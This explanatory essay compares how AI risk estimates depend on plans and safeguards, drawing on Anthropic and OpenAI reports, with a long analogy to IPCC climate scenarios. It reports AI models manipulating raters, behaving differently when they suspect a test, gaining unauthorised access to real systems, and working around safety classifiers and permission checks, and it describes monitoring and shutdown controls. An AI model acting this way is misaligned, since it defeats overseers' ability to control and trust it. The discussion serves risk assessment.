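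Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the interests of people alive today, who will all eventually die without much better medicine, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On that basis, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to an introductory note, Bostrom left for future work the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

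These conclusions don't contradict Gan's figures. A three-year pause could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to 2.3% and still be a bad choice for an 80-year-old who hopes AI will cure their illness. A figure labeled "risk of misaligned takeover" excludes that person's loss and any deaths from mirror life or nuclear war during the pause. A figure for "existential catastrophe from any cause" would include mirror life and nuclear war if they were severe enough, but not that person's loss.

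## Risk estimates for one company's safety plan

Gan and Roussel's group modelled the choices of whole countries. Risk estimates can also depend on a much narrower condition, such as AI companies following a particular safety plan. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works, gave an early estimate of the risk under such a plan to accompany a 2023 talk.

In the talk, Shlegeris imagined a company called Magma that is close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world. If Magma doesn't use its AI, there is a large risk that other developers' systems will cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its AI as fully as possible, that AI may seize control. Shlegeris said that a company in this position, if it had to act soon, would probably train a model on text from the internet and then reward the answers that people rated highly. This could still lead to a takeover. The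 model might understand the consequences of its answers better than the raters and manipulate them, or it might behave well only until it had real power. Magma would therefore also use other AI systems to help the raters, and would test the model by staging fake opportunities to seize power.

When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 10–20%. He regretted that the talk had treated this danger too lightly. His own estimate had once been much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic, so 10–20% had come to feel low. On reflection, he thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances. He suggested aiming instead for enough coordination to reduce the risk to about 1%, mainly by automating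 research over a decade rather than a year and by having much better arguments that the AI was safe.

This is only one person's account, but it suggests how an estimate tied to a plan can make the plan seem acceptable. A risk of 10–20% looks good beside a pessimist's 90%, or the 45% that Greenblatt later gave for Plan D, and terrible beside 1%. Leaving out the number would hardly help, since "a sensible plan with some remaining risk" sounds even more acceptable. It would help more to give the risk under the alternatives and how likely each alternative is. Shlegeris considered the plan unacceptable, but he thought it was worth pushing companies to do at least this well because he expected them to do something even riskier.

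### What Anthropic's "low" covers

AI companies now publish assessments of the risks from their own models. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rating appears in the model's system card, the technical document released with it, and updates the fuller assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Readers need both the system card and the report to work out what the rating is conditional on.

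The August report mainly assesses Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It covers events up to 15 July, so the evidence was a month old on publication. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this seems like quite a while. The system cards of later models describe what has changed. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

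The rating covers catastrophic harm from misaligned AI. Anthropic assesses automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons separately, so the rating excludes attacks by terrorists who get help from the model. Readers can easily read such an assessment too broadly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Anthropic clarified that some passages concerned only failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

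The period covered is less clear. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether the models of summer 2025 might act in ways that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. By that standard, a disaster in 2030 would count if a 2025 model had contributed to it by secretly sabotaging safety research, but not if a 2030 model had caused it entirely. The evaluation nonprofit METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. In practice, each rating applies until the next model or report replaces it.

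The rating also assumes that Anthropic's safeguards are in place. Inside the company, these include sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), software that blocks dangerous actions, checks on proposed code changes, and monitoring of the model's behaviour after the fact.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The most worrying possibility they cover is severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely", but thinks that if it does exist, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm, compared with "likely" for problems that it knows about or that arise only in certain situations. For the worst kind of misalignment, the rating therefore depends more on the model not having the problem than on the company's ability to contain it.

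Readers can interpret "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" differently. If they mean 1% and 70%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 5% × 45%, or 2.25%, which is 7.5 times as high. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because a misaligned model might never cause one.

Anthropic has four reasons for "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. None of them supports more than "unlikely" by itself. Together they could be much stronger, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that hid its goals well could pass the tests, and earlier models might have misled researchers in the same way.

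Tests are also less informative if a model recognises them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

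If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, test results can understate its misbehavior by a little or a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, but never when it suspects one. If it suspects 43% of them, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the rest, which are a better guide to its behavior in real use. If it secretly suspects 95%, that rate is 20%.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, but these labels don't show how large the increase was. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card had mistakenly given the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) later corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

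### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse, and misalignment on a much larger scale. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

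Another system can halt any model running on OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the control system goes down.

OpenAI wants to combine such measures into safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines on technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Each safety case would therefore be conditional on one training run under a stated set of safeguards, a much narrower condition than "OpenAI's safety plan".

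Parts of this condition are unusually precise. An inspector could check whether a training computer has an internet connection, or time how long a model takes to stop. But someone still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is even if a model can be stopped in 35 seconds. A capable model might do serious damage in that time, or the monitors might never raise the alarm.

Neither company states its overall judgement as a probability. Anthropic rates the risk as "low". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that the risks of a model with "High" capabilities be "sufficiently minimized" before release. For "Critical" capabilities, the same test applies during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework does not state how much risk the leaders would accept.

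### Why Hubinger can give 10% when Anthropic says "low"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

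This was less than a month after Anthropic published its "low" rating, but the two are compatible. The British radio station Gaydio reports that Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry is superintelligence, which could arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself. Hubinger was also one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 report by Bowman and colleagues, which rated the risk from Anthropic's models at the time as very low.

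Anthropic's rating is for particular Anthropic models with the company's safeguards in place. Hubinger's figure covers every model from every developer for ten years, including models not yet designed. To get from Anthropic's rating to Hubinger's figure, a forecaster has to add the chance that the safeguards are missing or don't work, the risk from rival developers, and the risk from later models. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

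| What the estimate covers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One company's current models for a year, with working safeguards | 0.01% |
| The same, allowing for safeguards that may not work | 0.019% |
| Five companies like this one | 0.095% |
| The same five over ten years, as their models become more dangerous | About 10% |

The second row assumes a 10% chance that the safeguards don't work as described, in which case the risk is ten times as high: 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.019%. The third row multiplies this by five. In the last row, the yearly risk grows by half each year because models become dangerous faster than safeguards improve, and it reaches about 3.7% by the tenth year.

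Later models account for most of the gap between 0.01% and 10%. Allowing for faulty safeguards roughly doubles the risk and adding rivals multiplies it by five, but adding nine more years of growing danger multiplies it by more than a hundred. The total also depends heavily on the growth rate, so two people who agree completely about Mythos 5.2 could still disagree about whether humanity will probably survive the decade. If the yearly risk grew by 20% instead of 50%, the ten-year risk would be about 2.4%, and if it doubled every year, it would be over 60%.

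The table treats the companies as independent, which they aren't. If they all use similar training methods, they may share a hidden flaw, which would make the combined risk less than five times the risk from one. Competition could raise the combined risk by making each company less careful. A forecaster would also have to convert the risk of catastrophe to the risk of extinction, since Anthropic's rating, unlike Hubinger's figure, includes disasters that leave survivors.

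Hubinger remarked that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. Until it has one, nobody can estimate the risk of superintelligence under its plan, which is a deeper problem with the last row. Forecasters instead have to guess what the company will do and what governments will require of it, so for the later years their estimate becomes close to an ordinary p(doom).

The two assessments are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether Mythos 5.2 should stay on the market needs to know the risk from Mythos 5.2. A treaty would also govern rivals and later models, so Hubinger's figure is more relevant to deciding whether to adopt one, although it doesn't measure how much a treaty would help. Gaydio reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger when calling for a treaty.

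### When the safeguards are missing

The table's 10% chance of faulty safeguards is an invented figure, but real safeguards have had faults. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. No one at the company had noticed the gap for eleven months. During that time, the published rating described a better-protected system than the one Anthropic was running.

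Companies also remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to test their full abilities, and a contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

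These tests were part of the company's effort to measure danger. An estimate of the risk "with safeguards" that covers only ordinary use would leave out some of the times when a model is least restricted. A condition should therefore specify whether it includes testing and training, as the first of OpenAI's three stages does.

A model can also evade safeguards that are switched on. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Because people use these models heavily, even that rate could mean many cases, since 0.01% of a hundred million outputs is 10,000. None of the cases Anthropic found was close to a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a rate of small violations into a probability of a large one.

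### What outside assessors check

An outsider can check whether a company is following its plan, and whether the risk under that plan is as low as the company believes. METR has mostly checked the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. METR was criticising the rigour of the argument, so the rating could still be correct.

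METR was more positive about the August report, for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

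A model that speeds up research raises the growth rate in the last row of the table. Even if it causes no harm itself, it could make the next ten years more dangerous because its successors would arrive sooner. A rating that covers only harm from the model's own misaligned actions would leave out this danger, so Anthropic has good reason to assess automated research separately.

METR had much less access when it reviewed the section on misalignment. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's written argument can find gaps in it, but they can't tell whether the monitoring works or whether staff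 follow the rules.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every leading AI company embed outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. These evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training methods. Most of this work would establish whether the condition behind a risk estimate holds, and a company's own staff may be reluctant to report that it doesn't.

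Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre it shares with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism is strongest if a company offers embedded assessors as a substitute for regulation. METR's findings against Anthropic show that it is willing to disagree in public, but they don't show what would happen if METR wanted to stop a release.

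OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four embedded assessors, and sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Using several assessors makes it easier to notice when one is too lenient, as long as more than one examines the same question. OpenAI also supports two California bills that would make assessment depend less on companies' goodwill. One covers the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other standards for AI auditors.

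### Why companies use words

OpenAI does not promise the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because, it says, new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails from records of many similar parts. There is no such record for the next AI model, and there has never been an AI takeover from which to calculate a rate.

Anthropic's report lists limitations that would apply whether the risk was stated in words or as a number. Models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it appears, and some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find than expected. Stating the risk as 0.3%, for example, would give the impression that someone had measured these uncertainties.

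Numerical estimates also attract attention that companies may not want. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, as either a communications blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. A rating of "low" is easier to defend to an investor than "1%", but nothing shows that Anthropic uses words in its ratings to avoid such attention.

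Mowshowitz says the ratings are ultimately based on "vibes," with Anthropic gathering a lot of data and then deciding whether the new model feels dangerous enough to cross a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants Anthropic to say in advance what test result would change its mind about biological weapons. Even without probabilities, that would let outsiders see whether the company kept to its own rule.

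As with p(doom), a rough range would avoid false precision. Aviation regulators attach numbers to their risk terms, so "extremely improbable" means roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Anthropic could define "low" as, for example, 0.1–1% over the life of a model, and state that this range is a judgement.

A range would also clarify what changed in August. Anthropic raised its rating because it had become less certain, which can raise the average estimate of risk even if the middle estimate stays the same. Suppose it had previously been sure that the risk was 0.1%, and now thought 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. The middle value would still be 0.1%, but the average would be 0.37%. The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show whether something like this happened or every estimate went up.

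### Risk thresholds judged by third parties

The risk ceiling that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026, and that Gan modelled, would require numerical risk estimates. Independent assessors would make these estimates based on what a company was actually doing, including any departures from its plan. The government would choose how much risk to allow, instead of the company deciding whether its own plan was safe enough.

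Gan's calculation showed that a monthly limit can still permit a high total risk. At the project's example limit of 1% a month, a company would accumulate a 10% risk in under 11 months. By comparison, a 10% risk over ten years, the bottom of Hubinger's range, averages only about 0.09% a month. The limit could still lower risk in the most dangerous period, because the 75% risk over 18 months in the AI Futures Project's illustrative race averages more than 7% a month.

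Assessors would find it hard to tell whether a company was above or below such a limit. METR could agree that a risk was "low" without deciding between 0.1% and 1%, but under this proposal that difference could determine whether a company had to slow down.

Assessors would also disagree, so the government would need a rule for combining their estimates. Suppose one assessor puts the risk at 0.3% a month and another at 3%. The ordinary average is 1.65%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities that differ by large factors, is about 0.95%, which is under it. Using the highest estimate would let a single pessimistic assessor stop a company. Companies would have a strong reason to look for one optimistic assessor if the rule used the lowest estimate.

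OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using several tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold, including how well the model predicts text. Assessors could measure text prediction far more reliably than existential risk. But OpenAI hasn't set the thresholds or explained how developers would show that their safeguards were adequate, so someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable at each threshold.

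## Climate projections published by scenario without probabilities

Climate scientists have reported conditional figures for decades, and they use numbers where AI companies mostly use words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates how much the world would warm under each of several emissions scenarios. A scenario specifies how much carbon dioxide (CO2) and other pollution people will emit each year. It comes with a storyline about population, economic growth and politics that could lead to those emissions. The latest assessment used five main scenarios. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives these estimates of average warming in 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900:

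| Scenario | CO2 emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Fall to net zero around 2050 | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | Fall to net zero after 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Stay near current levels until mid-century, then fall | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | Roughly double by 2100 | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

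In each name, the first number identifies the storyline, and the last gives the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The IPCC therefore gave a probability for the warming range in each row, but none for the scenarios. The Delphi study of AI experts likewise gave conditional figures without odds for the plans.

Climate projections are conditional on emissions, not on policies. A carbon tax, cheap solar power and a long recession could all lead to the same emissions, and the climate would respond in almost the same way to each. So it makes little difference whether a climate scientist treats low emissions as observed or imposed. A forecaster of AI risk, however, has to consider what caused a pause in AI development.

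### The dispute over scenario probabilities

The lack of probabilities for the scenarios is a problem for anyone who has to prepare for warming. If a port authority wants to know the chance of more than 3.6°C of warming, the answer depends mostly on which path the world takes, because the chance is about even under SSP3-7.0 but no more than about 5% under SSP2-4.5.

In 2000, the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* described 40 possible paths for emissions in a world without climate policy, grouped around four main storylines. The IPCC stressed that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" and chose not to estimate how likely any of them was.

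The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), a later paper on the dispute, explains the reasoning that policymakers need probabilities to judge the risk from climate impacts, and that experts are better equipped than users to estimate them, even if the estimates are subjective. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adds that, on this view, decision-makers who receive no probabilities will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

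Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two members of the team behind the scenarios, replied in July 2001. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wrote that scientists should "research all the potential outcomes, not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". According to van Vuuren and colleagues, the two argued that social systems are fundamentally different from natural ones. For example, scientists can use measurements to estimate how strongly the climate responds to CO2, but they can't measure what voters will want in 2070. Critics of subjective probabilities also thought that using them would disguise ignorance as expert opinion. Schneider answered in 2002 that experts on both natural and social systems often have to estimate probabilities for things nobody can measure.

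Users soon did what Schneider's side had predicted. On 20 July, 15 days after the reply appeared, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published probabilities for future warming in *Science*. Because the IPCC had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios, they treated 35 of them as equally likely.

If every scenario is given equal odds, the chance of a particular kind of future depends on how many scenarios of that kind someone has written. Two of the five scenarios in the IPCC's 2021 assessment have a best estimate of warming below 2°C, so equal odds would give such futures a 40% chance. If the IPCC had merged those two into one, the chance would have been 25%, although nothing about the world would have changed.

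Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices is still partly valid. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider it largely impossible to predict how people will respond to information. For example, if scientists announced a 40% chance of very high emissions, alarmed governments might act to lower that chance. Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk has the same problem, because people might respond to it in ways that change the risk.

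A compromise is to give probabilities within each storyline but not for the storylines themselves. Van Vuuren and colleagues tried this with a model of the world's energy system. Economic growth over a century is hard to assign probabilities to, partly because it depends on how closely countries trade and cooperate. But if a storyline specifies rapid globalisation, the plausible range of growth rates narrows. The team chose ranges for the model's most important inputs to suit each storyline, then ran the model 750 times with randomly drawn values. Without climate policy, total emissions from 2000 to 2100 ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. This range reflects both differences between storylines and uncertainty within them.

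Someone forecasting AI risk could use the same method. The effect of "an international slowdown" is hard to estimate because the phrase covers so many futures. It would be easier to estimate the chance that a deal lasts ten years if the United States and China trust each other's inspectors, and then make a separate estimate for the case where they don't.

### How the highest scenario became business as usual

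For its fifth assessment, in 2013, the IPCC used four scenarios called representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world without climate policy that burns enormous amounts of coal. Researchers had designed it as a high-emissions case, but according to a brief by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual.

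This label combined two mistakes. A world without climate policy could follow many paths, as the threefold range from the 2008 energy model shows, but people treated a high one as the only one. Governments had also already adopted some climate policies, so the world was no longer on even a typical no-policy path.

In January 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the "business as usual" label was misleading. Michael Mann, also a climate scientist, objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He wrote that Hausfather had argued a month earlier for about 3°C of warming under business as usual, rather than the 3–5°C usually given. An opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* had then relied heavily on that argument while dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. A lower baseline can therefore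 mislead people too, if they take it as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for scientists to stop using the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think the change would be very substantive. Dropping the term would still leave open which scenario a planner should use.

Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the world's total emissions had stayed within 1% of the scenario, and that it was also the best match up to mid-century for the policies governments had adopted or announced. This is a reasonable argument for using RCP8.5 to plan for the 2040s. It is much weaker evidence about 2100, because the scenarios differ most in the later decades. Whether a condition is realistic can therefore depend on the forecast's deadline.

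A letter in *Nature* that April responded to Hausfather and Peters with a different argument. DMDU Society's *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) recommends looking for strategies that work across a wide range of scenarios, which reduces the need to agree on probabilities. (DMDU stands for decision-making under deep uncertainty.) Planners can take the steps needed now and keep the option to change their plans later. For example, engineers could build a sea wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one.

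A regulator could use Li Gan's model of AI pauses in a similar way, favouring early safety research because it reduced the risk in all ten versions of the model. But this approach works only if some option does well in every scenario. A government choosing between Plan A and Plan S would still have to estimate how likely a deal is to break down.

### The scenarios published in 2026

Climate modelling groups have begun running a new set of seven scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. The full climate models will take time to produce results, so in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimated the warming with a simpler model. In the table, emissions are net of any CO2 that people remove from the air.

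| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | Like High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
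| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Cuts start later, then people remove more CO2 than they emit | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The set has no equivalent of RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider emissions that high implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly than those scenarios require. The new High scenario has half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5. The bottom of the range is also higher. SSP1-1.9 had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen, and the designers now think warming will inevitably pass 1.5°C for a time.

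The change at the top of the scenario range exaggerates how much the outlook has improved. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do, but Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to actual progress. The other 1°C arises because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely baseline. Someone who treated it as business as usual would credit governments and engineers with more than twice the progress they made.

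RCP8.5 projected how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a particular path. Scientists have changed their view of whether people would follow that path, but Hausfather's model still gives 4.9°C for RCP8.5 in 2100. US President Donald Trump instead took the change as an admission that the projections were wrong. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* quotes his post that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the High scenario, which is lower than RCP8.5, if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

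The new scenarios have no probabilities either. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that any estimate would require subjective judgements that climate researchers don't widely share. They still make a rough judgement of likelihood by including only "plausible" scenarios, meaning those with a non-negligible chance of happening. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

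*The apocalypse machine rolls on*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, complains that nobody has formally assessed which scenarios are plausible. The criticism is fair because a reader can't tell whether the High scenario has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and a port authority would treat those very differently. Researchers can ask experts for probabilities. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new scenario design, also worked on one such survey, Ho, Budescu and colleagues' *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019).

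### What business as usual contains

"Business as usual" can mean at least four things in climate research: no climate policy, the policies governments have put into practice, those policies plus the ones they have announced, or the policies people expect. The older IPCC baselines used the first meaning. According to a summary by TABLE, a food systems research platform, Schwalm and colleagues distinguished the second from the third, which they called "business as intended". The fourth is a forecast, so it requires estimating how likely governments are to carry out their plans.

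Van Vuuren and colleagues avoid the term for their new scenarios. They say clearly that High is not business as usual, since governments would have to abandon policies they already have. Medium comes closest, and its rules are specific:

- It includes only policies that governments were officially implementing in 2025.
- It leaves out promises that no policy supports, including national pledges under the Paris Agreement and targets for net zero emissions.
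- Existing policies continue to the end of the century, and governments add no new ones.
- Technology and other areas of policy can still change.

Under the second rule, emissions in the Medium scenario are higher in 2030 than governments have pledged. In the Low scenario, they are about as low as the pledges require. The third rule makes Medium a poor forecast, because governments will almost certainly change their climate policies over 75 years. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as the most likely scenario. Medium is a benchmark for measuring what a new policy would add.

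All seven scenarios also leave out the effects of climate change on society. In High, the world warms by more than 3°C, but the damage doesn't slow economic growth or make voters demand action. The designers did this so that other researchers can use the scenarios to estimate the damage without counting it twice. AI forecasters similarly have to decide whether to include society's response to accidents. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop, for example, expected a moderate catastrophe to make US limits on training compute more likely. The risk under business as usual therefore depends on whether governments are assumed to react to accidents as they normally would, and it is probably higher if they don't react.

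The rules for the Medium scenario would improve many AI estimates. For example, the phrase "existing practices" in the Delphi study's baseline would have covered the US restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in late June 2026 but not in July. A forecaster could avoid this change in meaning by writing "the laws in force and the safeguards in use on 1 December 2026, with no additions" and stating whether announced measures count.

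A baseline can become outdated even when it is clearly dated. Researchers finished the previous climate scenarios in 2015–17, using emissions data up to 2015. By the time the IPCC published its assessment in 2021, several of the years the scenarios projected had already passed. AI baselines can go out of date much faster, as the workshop's assumptions about open-source models did within two years. Falling costs can also change a baseline without any new policy, as cheap solar panels and batteries did for the climate. A table of AI risk by policy would therefore need frequent revision. Each revision should show how much of the change came from new policies, how much from new technology and how much from correcting a bad baseline, as Hausfather did for SSP5-8.5.

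### How far the comparison with AI holds

RCP8.5's history suggests that some people will treat the highest figure in a table as a forecast if the table doesn't show how likely each scenario is. In AI, that figure might be Daniel Kokotajlo's 90% risk of takeover in a race. An opponent of regulation could also quote the 2.3% in Gan's model without mentioning the three-year pause it requires. Publishing the odds of each plan beside its risk, as *AI 2040* did, makes this harder because readers can see that Kokotajlo gives the race a 30% chance.

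However, publishing probabilities alone might not have prevented the misuse of RCP8.5. Researchers study extreme scenarios partly because large changes in climate are easier to distinguish from natural variation in weather. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect modellers to need more simulations to tell the low scenarios apart. Studies of the most extreme future could therefore be common even if everyone agreed it was unlikely. Authors can reduce the confusion by stating what a scenario is for, such as testing whether a policy would still work in the worst plausible case.

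The comparison is weakest for the conditional figures themselves. Climate scientists can test their models against measurements. Hausfather used a model with 841 versions, which researchers selected and adjusted to match past warming and ocean heating. Nobody can check a model of AI takeover this way, and Gan had to assume how much safety research helps.

Climate models also share basic physics. The IPCC describes the relationship between total CO2 emissions and warming as nearly linear, and the table of new scenarios roughly fits this. Going from Medium to High adds about 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.4°C, and going from Low to Medium adds about 2,100 billion tonnes and 1.1°C, which is around half a degree per thousand billion tonnes in both cases. So people who disagree about politics can still agree on roughly how much warming a given amount of CO2 would cause. No one has found a measurable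 quantity that predicts the risk of AI takeover in this way. Computing power is the easiest candidate to measure, but the same amount could be safe or disastrous depending on how developers use it.

Climate projections are uncertain even within a single scenario. The range for Medium is 1.7°C wide, as large as the gap between the central estimates for the highest and lowest scenarios. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt differ by 45 percentage points on the AI risk in a race, about as much as the 47 points between Eli Lifland's estimates for a race and for Plan A. But the climate range comes from a model fitted to observations, whereas the gap between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt reflects two people's judgements. Collecting more judgements would show how widely opinions vary but would not settle who is right.

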